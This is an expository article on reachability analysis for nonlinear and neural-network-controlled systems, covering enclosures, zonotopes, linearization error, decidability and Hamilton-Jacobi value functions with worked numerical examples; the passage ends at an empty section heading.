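# Reachability analysis of nonlinear systems without approximation error, and its use in making learned controllers robust

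## Reachable sets and learned controllers

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory and formal verification, computes every state a dynamic system can reach from its possible starting states under all the outside influences it may encounter. Engineers use it mainly to prove safety. If none of the states a car can reach is a collision, the car cannot collide, provided the model of the car is accurate. The idea began with systems that move in discrete steps. In the early 1980s researchers started to prove properties of such systems automatically, a technique called model checking that the hardware industry now uses widely. In the 1990s others extended it to systems whose state changes continuously, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) recount in their survey *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. More recently, researchers have applied reachability analysis to machines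 controlled by neural networks, because a network's weights do not show how it will behave in states that were not in its training data.

### The system and its controller

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a car, position, heading and speed will often do. The input u is whatever the controller chooses, such as steering and acceleration. The disturbance w is whatever nobody chooses, such as wind or a slope in the road. The usual model is a differential equation,

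x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x' is the rate at which the state changes and f holds the physics. A car is nonlinear because its sideways movement depends on the sine of its heading, and doubling the heading does not double the sine.

The model assumes only that the disturbance stays inside a known bounded set W. In *Optimizing Sets of Solutions for Controlling Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Schürmann and Althoff require no probability distribution for the disturbance, and they also treat sensor errors as unknown values from a bounded set. A guarantee based on this assumption holds even for the worst signal W allows, but no longer applies if the real disturbance leaves W.

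Many methods work in discrete time instead, with x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)). In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute the change over each step by adding an unknown term from a bounded set to the current rate of change, then multiplying by the length of the step. Each state therefore has a set of possible successors. A proof about a discrete-time model does not cover what happens between steps.

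When a controller sets u as a function of the state, the closed-loop equation is x' = f(x, u(x), w), and only the starting state, the disturbance and any measurement error can still vary. For example, the system x' = x + u + w has a single number as its state and a disturbance w between −0.2 and 0.2. Without control, the state moves away from zero. With the control law u = −3x, the equation becomes x' = −2x + w, and the state returns towards zero.

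A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) with weights of 3 on the state and 1 on the input produces the gain of 3 here. LQR finds the best control law for a linear model when the cost is a weighted sum of the squared state and squared input over all future time. That law is a fixed linear feedback u = −Kx, and K comes from solving a single matrix equation. LQR ignores limits on the state and the input, and engineers apply it to a nonlinear system by using a linear model that holds near a reference trajectory.

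Model predictive control (MPC) handles constraints. As *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it, the controller measures the state, finds the sequence of inputs that minimises an objective over a finite horizon subject to the constraints, applies only the first input, and repeats the process with the horizon moved forward one step. The drawback is that the controller must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

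A learned controller is a control law, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training. In imitation learning, the network is trained to reproduce pairs of states and inputs from an expert controller, often an MPC scheme. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in a simulator or on the real machine, and training adjusts its parameters to lower its accumulated cost. Learned controllers are attractive because most of the computation happens before deployment and evaluating the trained network takes little time, as *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) explains. Their main weakness is handling constraints. In their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note that reinforcement learning struggles with safety, whereas MPC can guarantee that the system respects its constraints, relative to a particular model.

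A dynamical system with a neural network in the loop is called a neural feedback loop (also neural feedback system, or neural-network control system). *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) studies a version in which the plant evolves continuously, but the network computes the input only once per control period, and the input stays constant until the next period.

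A controller trained by imitation can bring a system close to violating its constraints. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, describes a network that learned from an MPC controller to steer a system from a box of starting states to the origin. Its simulated trajectories pass very near a constraint, which alone could make safety hard to prove.

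### Reachable sets, forwards and backwards

The forward reachable set at time t, or simply the reachable set, holds every state the system can be in at that time, over all initial states in a given set X0 and all disturbance signals with values in W:

R(t) = { ξ(t; x0, w) : x0 in X0, w(s) in W for all s from 0 to t }.

Here ξ(t; x0, w) is the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x0 under the disturbance w. If no controller is in place yet, the definition also ranges over all permitted inputs, so the set contains every state the system could reach under any of them. The reachable tube over a time interval is the union of the reachable sets at all times in that interval.

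In the one-number system under u = −3x, suppose the state starts anywhere between 1 and 2. At time t, the state is its starting value times e^(−2t), plus or minus at most 0.1(1 − e^(−2t)) from the disturbance. The reachable set at t = 1 is therefore the interval from 0.049 to 0.357, while the tube from t = 0 to t = 1 runs from 0.049 to 2. Safety normally depends on the tube, since a car that ends up in its lane may still have left it on the way.

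A backward reachable set contains all states from which a system can reach a target set within a given time. The definition must also specify how inputs and disturbances are treated. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, distinguishes two cases. When the target is a set of unsafe states, the set contains every state from which, whatever the input, some disturbance drives the system into the target. When the target is a goal, the set contains every state from which some input brings the system to the goal whatever the disturbance.

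Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, illustrate the unsafe case with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The first aircraft's control is the input, and the second's is the disturbance. The backward set contains the positions from which the two may come closer than five miles even if the first is controlled as well as possible. At every instant, the disturbance can respond to the current input but not to future inputs, so that a guarantee holds in the worst case. The paper uses "backward reachable set" more narrowly than the definition above, only for arrival at exactly the end of the horizon, and "backward reachable tube" for arrival at any time within it. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) also uses "tube" for the version with a time horizon.

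Once the controller is fixed, only the disturbance can vary, and Akinwande and colleagues distinguish the states that *must* reach the target from those that *may* reach it. In the small example, the target is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 at exactly t = 1. Every start within 0.84 of zero must reach it whatever the disturbance, while every start within 2.12 may reach it, depending on the disturbance. A start at 1.5 therefore may reach the target but is not guaranteed to.

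### What a computed set can prove

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. Althoff and colleagues note that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Tools therefore compute an outer approximation, or enclosure, which is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, or an inner approximation, which is guaranteed to lie inside it. Some methods remove part or all of the approximation error under special conditions.

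Suppose the reachable set runs from 0.049 to 0.357, and a tool returns an enclosure from 0 to 0.4 and an inner approximation from 0.1 to 0.3. If the unsafe states begin at 0.5, the enclosure does not overlap them, so the system is provably safe at that moment. If they begin at 0.25, the inner approximation overlaps them, so some combination of starting state and disturbance provably leads to a violation. If they begin at 0.38 the system is safe, and if they begin at 0.33 it is not, but the computation is inconclusive in both cases because the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states and the inner approximation does not. A loose enclosure can therefore cause a false alarm, which Rober names as a main obstacle for neural feedback loops over long horizons.

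Backward sets reverse part of this pattern, because proving arrival at a goal calls for an inner approximation.

| Computed set | Finding | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure of the reachable tube | contains no unsafe state | the system is safe |
| Inner approximation of the reachable tube | contains an unsafe state | a violation is possible |
| Enclosure of the reachable set at time t | lies inside the goal | every trajectory is in the goal at time t |
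| Enclosure of the states that may reach an unsafe set | contains no initial state | the system is safe |
| Inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal | contains every initial state | every trajectory reaches the goal |

Inner approximations are less common than outer ones. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) develops a method that computes an enclosure of the reachable set, then shrinks it until it excludes every state reachable from the boundary of the initial set.

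Each test simulation follows one starting state under one disturbance signal. A single unsafe run is enough to show that the system is unsafe, but proving it safe would take infinitely many runs, as Wetzlinger notes, because the starting states and disturbances vary continuously. If one starting state in a million leads to a crash, a thousand random simulations will miss it with probability 99.9%, and a hundred thousand will still miss it about 90% of the time. Akinwande and colleagues report that industry relies widely on sampling because it scales to large systems, which is a sound reason to use it for finding faults.

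A proof can use simulations if there is a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories drift apart, because each run then covers a region around it. For linear systems, Wetzlinger describes methods in which n + 1 runs are enough to cover a whole box of initial states in n dimensions. Nonlinear systems generally need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the dimension.

An enclosure covers every run, including those that nobody thought to try, but only of the model. According to the *AROC 2026 Manual* (Kochdumper, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), which documents a toolbox for building verified controllers, the guarantee carries over to the real machine only if the model includes all of the machine's behaviours. Wetzlinger's proofs likewise assume reliable hardware and a correct implementation.

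### Describing sets with numbers

A computer needs a finite description of a set. Much of the work uses convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it; for finitely many points it consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Reachable sets of nonlinear systems are generally not convex, and the hull then includes states that the system cannot reach. These extra states don't matter for a convex constraint such as a speed limit, which holds on the hull exactly when it holds on the set. But if a car may pass an obstacle on either side, its reachable positions can wrap around the obstacle while the hull covers it, and then it is impossible to prove with a convex enclosure that the car is safe at that moment.

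A zonotope is the convex set of points formed by adding generator vectors to a centre, with each vector scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. Schilling and colleagues give an example in the plane with centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Setting all four factors to 1 gives the corner (2.2, 2.9). The set extends 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 horizontally to either side of the centre, so the first coordinate runs from 0.8 to 3.2. The same calculation gives a range of 0.1 to 2.9 for the second. The shape has eight sides and is completely described by five pairs of numbers, the centre and the four generators.

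The saving from using generators grows with dimension. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners but needs only ten generators, and a formula that Schürmann and Althoff quote gives a maximum of 335,920 faces for a ten-dimensional zonotope with 20 generators. Zonotopes also make calculations for linear systems simple. To apply a linear map, a program multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. To add a disturbance that is itself a zonotope, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators.

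Nonlinear dynamics do not fit this scheme directly. A common remedy is to replace them with a linear model near the current state, bound the linearization error (the difference between the two), and treat that error as an additional disturbance. The enclosure is still valid, but the added disturbance makes it larger.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far such a set is from the true one. It is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. For the true interval from 0.049 to 0.357 and the enclosure from 0 to 0.4, it is 0.049, the gap at the lower end. Because only the largest gap counts, one thin spike on an otherwise tight enclosure gives a large value.

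### The reach-avoid problem

In a reach-avoid problem, a controller must steer every state in an initial set into a target set in a fixed time, without violating any state or input constraints, whatever the disturbance. In Schürmann and Althoff's example, a car must reach a goal position while staying out of other lanes, avoiding other traffic and keeping below a maximum speed, with limited acceleration, braking and steering. Its exact starting state is unknown because its sensors are noisy. Trajectory optimisation solves the problem efficiently for a single known initial state with no disturbance, but for a set of initial states it would have to solve a separate problem for each of uncountably many states.

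In terms of reachable sets, the requirements are that the reachable set at the final time lies inside the target, that the tube stays within the permitted states, and that the inputs the control law produces along the tube, measurement errors included, stay within the permitted inputs. If enclosures of these sets meet all three conditions, so do the true sets. If the designer fixes the target beforehand, there may be no controller that reaches it under the given constraints and in the time available. In most of their work, Schürmann and Althoff therefore leave the final set open and look for the controller that makes it as small as possible around a desired end state.

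## What "without approximation error" can mean

Researchers attach the words "exact" and "error-free" to at least five different results, and a small system is enough to tell them apart. Its state has two parts, x and y, which follow

x' = 0, y' = x².

The system starts with y = 0 and x anywhere between −1 and 1, with no disturbance. Because x never changes, y grows at the constant rate x². At t = 1 the reachable set is therefore the arc of the parabola y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1.

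### Five claims about one arc

In the strictest sense, a method is exact if the set it computes equals the reachable set. For the arc, the conditions y = x² and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 describe the reachable set exactly, so they determine whether any given state is reachable at t = 1. The state (0, 0.5), for example, is unreachable, even though reachable states lie below it and on both sides.

Some methods compute the convex hull exactly. The hull of the arc is the filled region between the parabola and the line y = 1, so it contains states that are not on the arc, such as (0, 0.5). These extra states do not matter for a convex constraint, but the hull describes the reachable set rather poorly, since its point (0, 1) lies 0.87 from the nearest point of the arc. A theorem that builds the hull from a family of extremal trajectories is exact only for the hull.

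In other work, the part without approximation error is an equation. The arc is the set of states where V(x, y, t) = max(|x| − 1, |y − t·x²|) is at most zero at t = 1, and V satisfies a partial differential equation that contains no approximation. Value functions describe reachable sets in the same way for much harder systems, but there nobody can write V down, so a computer has to solve the equation on a grid, which introduces error. With grid points 0.1 apart, V is zero at only three of them, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so interpolating even perfect grid values would reduce the arc to those three points. A set with no thickness is the worst case, and for a thick set the error stays near the boundary. The error can go either way, so the computed set is not guaranteed to be an enclosure or an inner approximation until someone bounds the error and allows for it.

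An enclosure may also come with a guarantee that the user can make it as tight as desired. Suppose we cut the range of x into N equal pieces and draw the smallest box around each piece of the arc. The boxes together enclose the arc, and the tallest has height 4/N − 4/N², so every point in them is within 4/N of a reachable state. The gap is under 0.4 with ten boxes and under 0.004 with a thousand. It never reaches zero, but enough boxes will bring it below any positive tolerance.

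Soundness alone is the weakest of the five claims. The box [−1, 1] × [0, 1] contains the arc. It is the smallest such box, so more computation will not improve it. Its Hausdorff distance from the arc is 0.87, the same as the hull's, although its area is 2 and the hull's is 4/3.

The differences matter when the computed set overlaps the unsafe states. If the set is exact, the violation is real. If it is the hull, the overlap may be a false alarm, and the method can do no more to settle the question. With an adjustable enclosure, the engineer can refine the set and try again, and will eventually prove safety if the reachable set keeps some distance from the unsafe states. With a fixed gap, the engineer needs another method.

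### Where the error comes from

A computer represents sets using some family of shapes, and the reachable set may not belong to that family. No single box, zonotope or other convex shape can match the arc exactly, so an error remains even when every calculation is perfect.

The error gets worse when a method wraps the set in a simple shape at every time step and then propagates the wrapping. Suppose a system rotates a square with sides of length 1 about its centre, and a tool stores only upright boxes. After a turn of 45 degrees, the smallest upright box has sides of 1.41. After eight such turns, the square is back where it began, but the box has sides of 16. With smaller steps the box grows even more, by a factor that approaches e^(2π), about 535, over a full revolution. Zonotopes avoid the problem for rotations and other linear maps, but the disturbance lengthens their list of generators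 at every step. Wetzlinger describes how tools then shorten the list, usually by wrapping the set in a simpler zonotope. Some propagation schemes for linear systems also keep errors from growing between steps.

Time steps and grids contribute errors that interact. Rieger and Wawryk (2023), in *Towards optimal space-time discretization for reachable sets of nonlinear control systems*, study Euler's method, which follows a straight line over each step of length h and rounds the resulting states to a grid of spacing ρ. Let L be a bound on how strongly the dynamics change from one state to another, and P a bound on the speed of the motion. For equal steps, their result limits the Hausdorff distance between the computed and the true set, at any step up to time T, to

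e^(LT)·ρ/2 + (e^(LT) − 1)·(P·h + ρ/2 + ρ/(2Lh)).

The last term has h in its denominator, so shorter steps on an unchanged grid eventually make the bound worse. The usual choice is to shrink ρ in proportion to h², which takes a lot of computation. With L, P and T all equal to 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 259 steps and a grid spacing of about 0.000015. A reachable set the size of a unit square then contains about 4.5 billion grid points. Rieger and Wawryk reduce the work by refining the steps and grid only where this lowers the bound most for the extra computation.

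Sampling leaves gaps between the runs. Three simulations of the small system, from x = −1, 0 and 1, end at the corners of a triangle that does not contain the reachable state (0.5, 0.25).

The remaining source is the linearization error, which most tools for nonlinear systems have to deal with at every step.

### Conservative linearization, one step at a time

The map f(x) = x − x² increases on the interval from 0 to 0.5, so the exact image of that interval after one application runs from f(0) = 0 to f(0.5) = 0.25. Conservative linearization encloses this image in three steps.

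1. Linearise. At the midpoint 0.25, f has the value 0.1875 and the slope 0.5. The linear model is 0.1875 + 0.5(x − 0.25), and over the interval it takes values from 0.0625 to 0.3125.
2. Bound the remainder. By Taylor's theorem, the linearization error is half the second derivative times (x − 0.25)². The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the error is −(x − 0.25)², which lies between −0.0625 and 0.
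3. Add the remainder as a disturbance. The sum of the two intervals is the enclosure from 0 to 0.3125.

The upper end is too high by 0.0625 because the two intervals are added as if they were independent, although both depend on the same x. The linear model reaches 0.3125 only at x = 0.5, where the error is −0.0625. The enclosure combines that value with an error of 0, which occurs only at x = 0.25. Polynomial zonotopes avoid this overestimate by keeping a squared term tied to the variable it came from.

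Plain interval arithmetic treats x and x² as unrelated. It subtracts the range of x², 0 to 0.25, from the range of x, 0 to 0.5, and gives −0.25 to 0.5. *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) describes a generally tighter method, which starts from the value at one point and bounds the slope over the whole interval. Here the slope lies between 0 and 1, and the enclosure is −0.0625 to 0.4375. The same slopes can also give an inner approximation. For x² − x on the interval from 2 to 3, where the slope is at least 3, Goubault and Putot obtain 2.25 to 5.25, which lies inside the true range of 2 to 6. For x − x² on the interval from 0 to 0.5, their formula gives only the single point 0.1875, because the slope falls to zero at the right-hand end.

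Applying the map repeatedly shows how differently the errors develop:

| Applications of the map | True set | Linearization with remainder | Plain interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.250 | 0 to 0.313 | −0.25 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.188 | 0 to 0.239 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.152 | 0 to 0.196 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.129 | 0 to 0.167 | −1.31 to 0.50 |

All of these enclosures are sound. The true set and its linearised enclosure both shrink, while the plain interval enclosure grows until it is useless.

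Splitting the initial interval tightens the linearised enclosure. With two halves, each linearised at its own midpoint, the upper end after one step drops from 0.3125 to 0.2656. With N pieces the excess is 0.0625/N², so a hundred pieces leave less than 0.00001. For this map, then, a user can make the enclosure from conservative linearization as tight as desired.

With a differential equation, bounding the remainder is also circular, because the remainder depends on the states that the system visits during the time step, which the step is supposed to compute. Rungger and Zamani (2018), in *Accurate reachability analysis of uncertain nonlinear systems*, handle this by guessing an error bound e and then checking it. Their algorithm linearises at a point roughly where the centre of the set will be halfway through the step, and computes the reachable tube of the linear system with every disturbance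 from −e to e added. It then bounds the actual linearisation error over that tube. If that bound is at most e, the tube encloses the nonlinear one. Otherwise the algorithm splits the set of states and restarts the step with the pieces.

Splitting is allowed for states but not for disturbances, as an example from Rungger and Zamani shows. Two variables follow x1' = 1 and x2' = x1·w, starting from (−1, 0), with w between −1 and 1. At t = 2, x2 can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the extreme values occur when w jumps from one end of its range to the other at t = 1. If the range of w is split into a negative and a positive half, each half on its own gives x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, because neither permits the jump. The union of the two results misses half of the reachable interval, so it is not an enclosure.

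A scheme that linearises in the state and the disturbance together therefore leaves a fixed gap between its enclosure and the reachable set. Suppose x' = 1/(1 + w²), starting at 0, with w again between −1 and 1. The speed always lies between 0.5 and 1, so the reachable set at t = 1 is exactly the interval from 0.5 to 1. Linearising at w = 0 gives a constant speed of 1, and the standard bound on the remainder is also 1, so the enclosure runs from 0 to 2. Its Hausdorff distance from the true set is 1, twice the length of that set. Shorter time steps do not reduce the remainder, because it depends on the range of w. A higher-order polynomial does not help either, because its remainder bound does not shrink. Rungger and Zamani linearise only in the state and enclose the set of possible speeds directly, which removes the gap in this example.

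### Why exact sets are out of reach in general

One obstacle is that a numerical program can evaluate a function at only finitely many points. *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (Platzer and Clarke, 2007) proves that, for this reason, a program cannot always decide whether a system reaches an unsafe state if it can evaluate the flow (the function that gives the state at time t for each starting state) and all its derivatives at any points it chooses, but has no formula for the flow. Suppose the program correctly reports that a function equal to zero everywhere never reaches an unsafe level. It must have stopped after finitely many evaluations. Some polynomial matches every value and derivative the program evaluated, but rises above the unsafe level somewhere between those points. Given that polynomial, the program would receive the same numbers and give the same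 answer, which would now be wrong.

The result is strong, because it holds however large an error the user tolerates, and even if every function is a polynomial in one variable with rational coefficients. The program lacks a bound on the slope. If it is given a number b that the magnitude of the slope never exceeds, and it samples the function so that every point lies within δ of a sample, then the samples determine the whole function to within b·δ. For a differential equation, a Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how strongly the rate of change varies with the state, plays the same role. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart are then at most e^(ℓt)·d apart at time t. Platzer and Clarke emphasise that the program needs the actual value of the constant, and that knowing one exists is not enough. Even a known value can be of little practical help. With ℓ = 1 and t = 10 the factor e^(ℓt)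 is about 22,000, and the equation x' = ℓx attains it, so no better general bound is possible.

Refinement can still find real faults. Platzer and Clarke built a program that approximates the flow, tests for safety with the error bound included, and halves the tolerance if the test fails. They applied it to a roundabout manoeuvre for aircraft on conflicting courses. Others had verified the manoeuvre for aircraft meeting at right angles. For other angles, the program found flights in which the two aircraft come within about 0.0016 miles of each other, although the required separation is five miles.

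With no limit on time, either a system's continuous motion or its switching between modes can be enough to make reachability undecidable (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2022). The usual proof constructs a system that simulates an arbitrary computer program, storing the program's memory in the digits of the state, and that reaches its target exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide reachability for every such system. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved undecidability even for systems whose rate of change is constant within each region of the state space.

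### Systems that reduce to real algebra

These results rule out a method that works for all systems, but not methods for special classes. The main tool for these is Tarski's theorem that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The arc can be described this way, since a state (x, y) is reachable at t = 1 if there exists a starting value x0 between −1 and 1 with x = x0 and y = x0². Quantifier elimination, the procedure behind the theorem, removes x0 and returns y = x² with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Platzer and Clarke point out that this works for every flow that is polynomial in time and in the starting state, provided that polynomial inequalities also describe the initial set.

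Most linear systems have exponential solutions, such as x0·e^(−2t). Lafferriere, Pappas and Yovine showed in 2001 that for some families a change of variables makes them polynomial. Chen (2016), in *Decidability of the Reachability for LDSs*, credits them with the approach and states the question it answers: can the system get from a given initial set into a given unsafe set at any time, with no upper limit? Polynomial inequalities must describe both sets. For systems of the form x' = Ax + u(t), the families are:

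- A is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero, and u is polynomial in time. The solutions are then polynomials in t. An object moving under a known constant force is an example.
- A is diagonalisable with rational eigenvalues, and u is a sum of exponentials with rational rates. With z = e^(−t), the solution x0·e^(−2t) becomes x0·z², where z lies between 0 and 1.
- A is diagonalisable with purely imaginary eigenvalues, and u is a sum of sines and cosines, again with rational rates. Two variables c and s with c² + s² = 1 replace the cosine and the sine.

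The coefficients in u may be uncertain, within limits described by polynomial inequalities. But this form of u excludes disturbances that vary freely in time within a bounded set, which is the kind robust control has to withstand. It also excludes damped oscillations, because a damped oscillation is a decaying exponential times a cosine.

*Decidability of the Reachability for a Family of Linear Vector Fields* (2015) extends the approach to linear systems with nonlinear inputs, which may contain exponential expressions. The proof uses a version of Tarski's algebra that includes certain exponential functions. The decision procedure is faster when all constraints are open sets.

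Nonlinear systems qualify if they are solvable as defined in *Reachability Analysis for Solvable Dynamical Systems* (Gan and colleagues, 2018). Their state variables must divide into ordered groups, with each group's rate of change linear in its own variables but possibly nonlinear in those of earlier groups. In the system x' = −x, y' = −2y + x², for example, one first solves for x. The equation for y is then linear with a known input, and its solution is (y0 + x0²·t)·e^(−2t). Gan and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable when the matrices of the linear parts are all nilpotent, all have only real eigenvalues, or all have only purely imaginary ones. The arc's system belongs to the nilpotent family. A robot arm or a car with tyre friction generally belongs to none of these families, since its variables influence each other in both directions.

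*Reachable Sets of Homogeneous Polynomial Dynamical Systems Using Exact Solutions* (Purohit, Chen and Vasudevan, 2024) studies systems in which every term has the same degree. For example, the one-variable equation x' = −x³ has the solution x0/√(1 + 2x0²t). Because this solution increases with x0, the reachable set can be calculated from the end points of the initial interval alone. If x0 lies between 1 and 2, the exact reachable set at t = 1 runs from 1/√3 (about 0.577) to 2/3.

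Even where algebra gives the exact set, computing it is slow. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (Goubault and Putot, 2023) notes that the running time of the practical algorithm for quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The paper tests the algorithm on a simple vehicle with a position in the plane and a heading, moving for half a second under a constant steering input and a constant disturbance. The solution is not polynomial, so it was first replaced with a Taylor polynomial and a bounded remainder, which means the method could give only an enclosure of the exact set. Mathematica timed out on the full problem. It found separate ranges for the two position coordinates in about 25 and 12 seconds, and for the heading in 0.05 seconds. Together those ranges form a box, which reintroduces the error due to shape.

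### When an enclosure can be made as tight as desired

For most systems, the realistic goal is an enclosure whose gap from the true reachable set can be adjusted. Collins (2004), in *Continuity and computability of reachable sets*, asks when this is possible if a computer has only better and better approximations of the system. These approximations bound the system's values over whole regions, which Platzer and Clarke's point evaluations do not. For unlimited time, Collins uses the chain-reachable set, which contains every state that the system can reach with arbitrarily small nudges at each step. He proves that enclosures can approach the chain-reachable set, provided it is bounded, and that they can approach the reachable set to any accuracy only if the two sets coincide (up to boundary points).

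His example shows how they can differ. The state changes from x to ε + x + x² − 9x⁴ at every step and starts between −1/3 and 0. If ε is zero, the state rises towards 0 but never passes it. If ε is positive, however small, the state eventually passes 0 and settles near 1/3. The reachable set over all time therefore jumps as ε increases from zero, and no computation that uses only an approximate value of ε can determine which set is right. The difference can take a long time to appear. With ε at one millionth, the state takes roughly 3,000 steps to get past the region around 0.

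The situation is much better over a finite time. Collins quotes a theorem by Puri, Varaiya and Borkar that, if the dynamics are Lipschitz, a program can enclose the reachable set at any fixed time to within any chosen Hausdorff distance. Without the Lipschitz condition, a tiny change to the dynamics can greatly change the reachable set, even at a fixed time. For example, the equation x' = √|x| has many solutions starting from 0, since the state may rest there for any length of time before moving. The reachable set at time t is the whole interval from 0 to t²/4. Adding a tiny positive constant to the right-hand side shrinks the set to a single point near t²/4, while adding a tiny negative constant leaves it near 0.

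Rungger and Zamani prove a similar guarantee for their linearization algorithm, with disturbances that vary freely in time. The disturbance set must be compact, the set of possible rates of change at each state must be compact and convex, and the dynamics must have continuous first and second derivatives with respect to the state. The reachable tube must stay within a bounded region up to the final time. The system x' = x² started from 1 fails this condition if the final time is 1 or later, because its state becomes infinite at t = 1. The routines for linear systems and for enclosing the set of rates must be accurate to any tolerance. Under these conditions, the algorithm stops with the accuracy the user asked for if the step length, error bound and tolerance are chosen suitably. The theorem gives no bound on the computing time. For the total error to shrink in proportion to the step length,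 the tolerance for the set of rates has to shrink with the square of the step length.

Stronger guarantees exist for narrower classes of systems. For linear systems with constant coefficients and bounded disturbances, Wetzlinger's algorithm computes an enclosure of any chosen accuracy and tunes its own parameters. For nonlinear systems without inputs, *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets for Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (Li, Mosaad and colleagues, 2018) gives both enclosures and inner approximations to any chosen precision. The method starts from the Hamilton-Jacobi framework, expands the function that describes the set's evolution as a series guaranteed to converge within a bounded region, and truncates the series when it is accurate enough.

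## Exact reachable sets from a value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability represents a set of states with a function that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. As with the parabola arc above, the equation for this function is exact, and the error comes from solving it numerically. The computation needed to solve it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

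### From a yes-or-no question to an equation

Suppose the target is a set of unsafe states. The method starts from a function g that is zero or negative exactly on the target, such as the distance to the target's edge, counted as negative inside. The control tries to maximize g at the end of the horizon, and the disturbance tries to minimize it. The value V(x, t) is the final g when the system starts at x with time t remaining and both sides play optimally. If V(x, t) ≤ 0, the disturbance can force the system to be in the target exactly at the end of the horizon, so the backward reachable set consists of the states where V(x, t) ≤ 0. Bansal and colleagues describe this step as turning a game that is won or lost into a game with a score.

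With no time remaining, V equals g. With a little more time h, the value at x is the value at the state the system moves to during h:

V(x, t + h) ≈ max over u of min over w of V(x + h·f(x, u, w), t).

Expanding the right-hand side for small h gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

∂V/∂t = H(x, ∇V), with H(x, p) = max over u of min over w of p·f(x, u, w),

where ∇V is the gradient of V in the state. The function H is the Hamiltonian.

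The system x' = w, with w between −1 and 1 and the target |x| ≤ r, has a solution short enough to check by hand. Here g(x) = |x| − r, and the disturbance lowers V fastest by moving towards zero at full speed, so the equation is ∂V/∂t = −|∂V/∂x|. Its solution is

V(x, t) = max(|x| − t, 0) − r.

Where |x| is greater than t, V falls at rate 1 and has slope 1 or −1 in x. Where |x| is less than t, the disturbance has time to reach the centre, and V stays at −r. V is zero or negative exactly when |x| ≤ r + t, so the reachable set grows by one unit per unit of time on each side.

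This V has kinks, where it has no slope, so the equation needs a rule for choosing among candidate solutions. For example, the function |x| − t − r also starts from g and satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0. But if r is negative, the target is empty, and this function still eventually becomes negative near x = 0, which would wrongly imply that the system can reach the target from there. The theory selects the correct candidate, called the viscosity solution, by testing smooth functions that touch each candidate at its kinks.

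The backward reachable tube can be larger than the set for arrival at exactly time t. Suppose the example also has a control u between −2 and 2, so that x' = u + w, and r = 1. The control can overcome the disturbance, so the set for arrival at exactly time t shrinks to |x| ≤ 1 − t. But a system that starts inside the target has already reached it, so the equation for the tube also requires that V never exceed g, which keeps the tube at |x| ≤ 1.

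If the target is a goal, the control minimises the value and the disturbance maximises it. With constraints, the control chooses the arrival time that minimises the larger of g on arrival and the worst constraint violation up to then. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, recall the theorem that the resulting value is the unique viscosity solution of its equation, and that the states where it is not positive are exactly those from which the system can reach the goal safely. Their extension allows the system to break a minor constraint for a limited total time, and needs an extra state variable to record the time used.

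The solution also gives a controller. At each state, the best input attains the maximum in H, which pushes the system towards higher values of V. Many designs use this controller only as a safety filter that takes over from an ordinary controller when V comes close to zero.

### What each side knows

In H, the minimum over w sits inside the maximum over u because the disturbance, as before, may respond to the current input. Swapping the order can change the set. Suppose x' = u·w, where u and w can each only be −1 or 1, and the states with x ≤ 0 are unsafe. If w may depend on the current u, it can always take the opposite sign, so x falls at speed 1 and every start with x ≤ t is unsafe. If u may instead depend on the current w, the controller can always match its sign, and only the starts with x ≤ 0 are unsafe.

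Wind does not react to steering commands, but the pessimistic order lets the disturbance respond to the controller's input. Bansal and colleagues justify this by pointing out that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever input the controller chooses.

For many vehicle models, the order in which u and w are chosen makes no difference, because they enter as separate terms, x' = f(x) + G(x)u + E(x)w, and the best choice of one does not depend on the other. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (Sutavani and Vaidya, 2026) assumes that both orders give the same value, which is called the Isaacs condition.

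### Grids and how to split them

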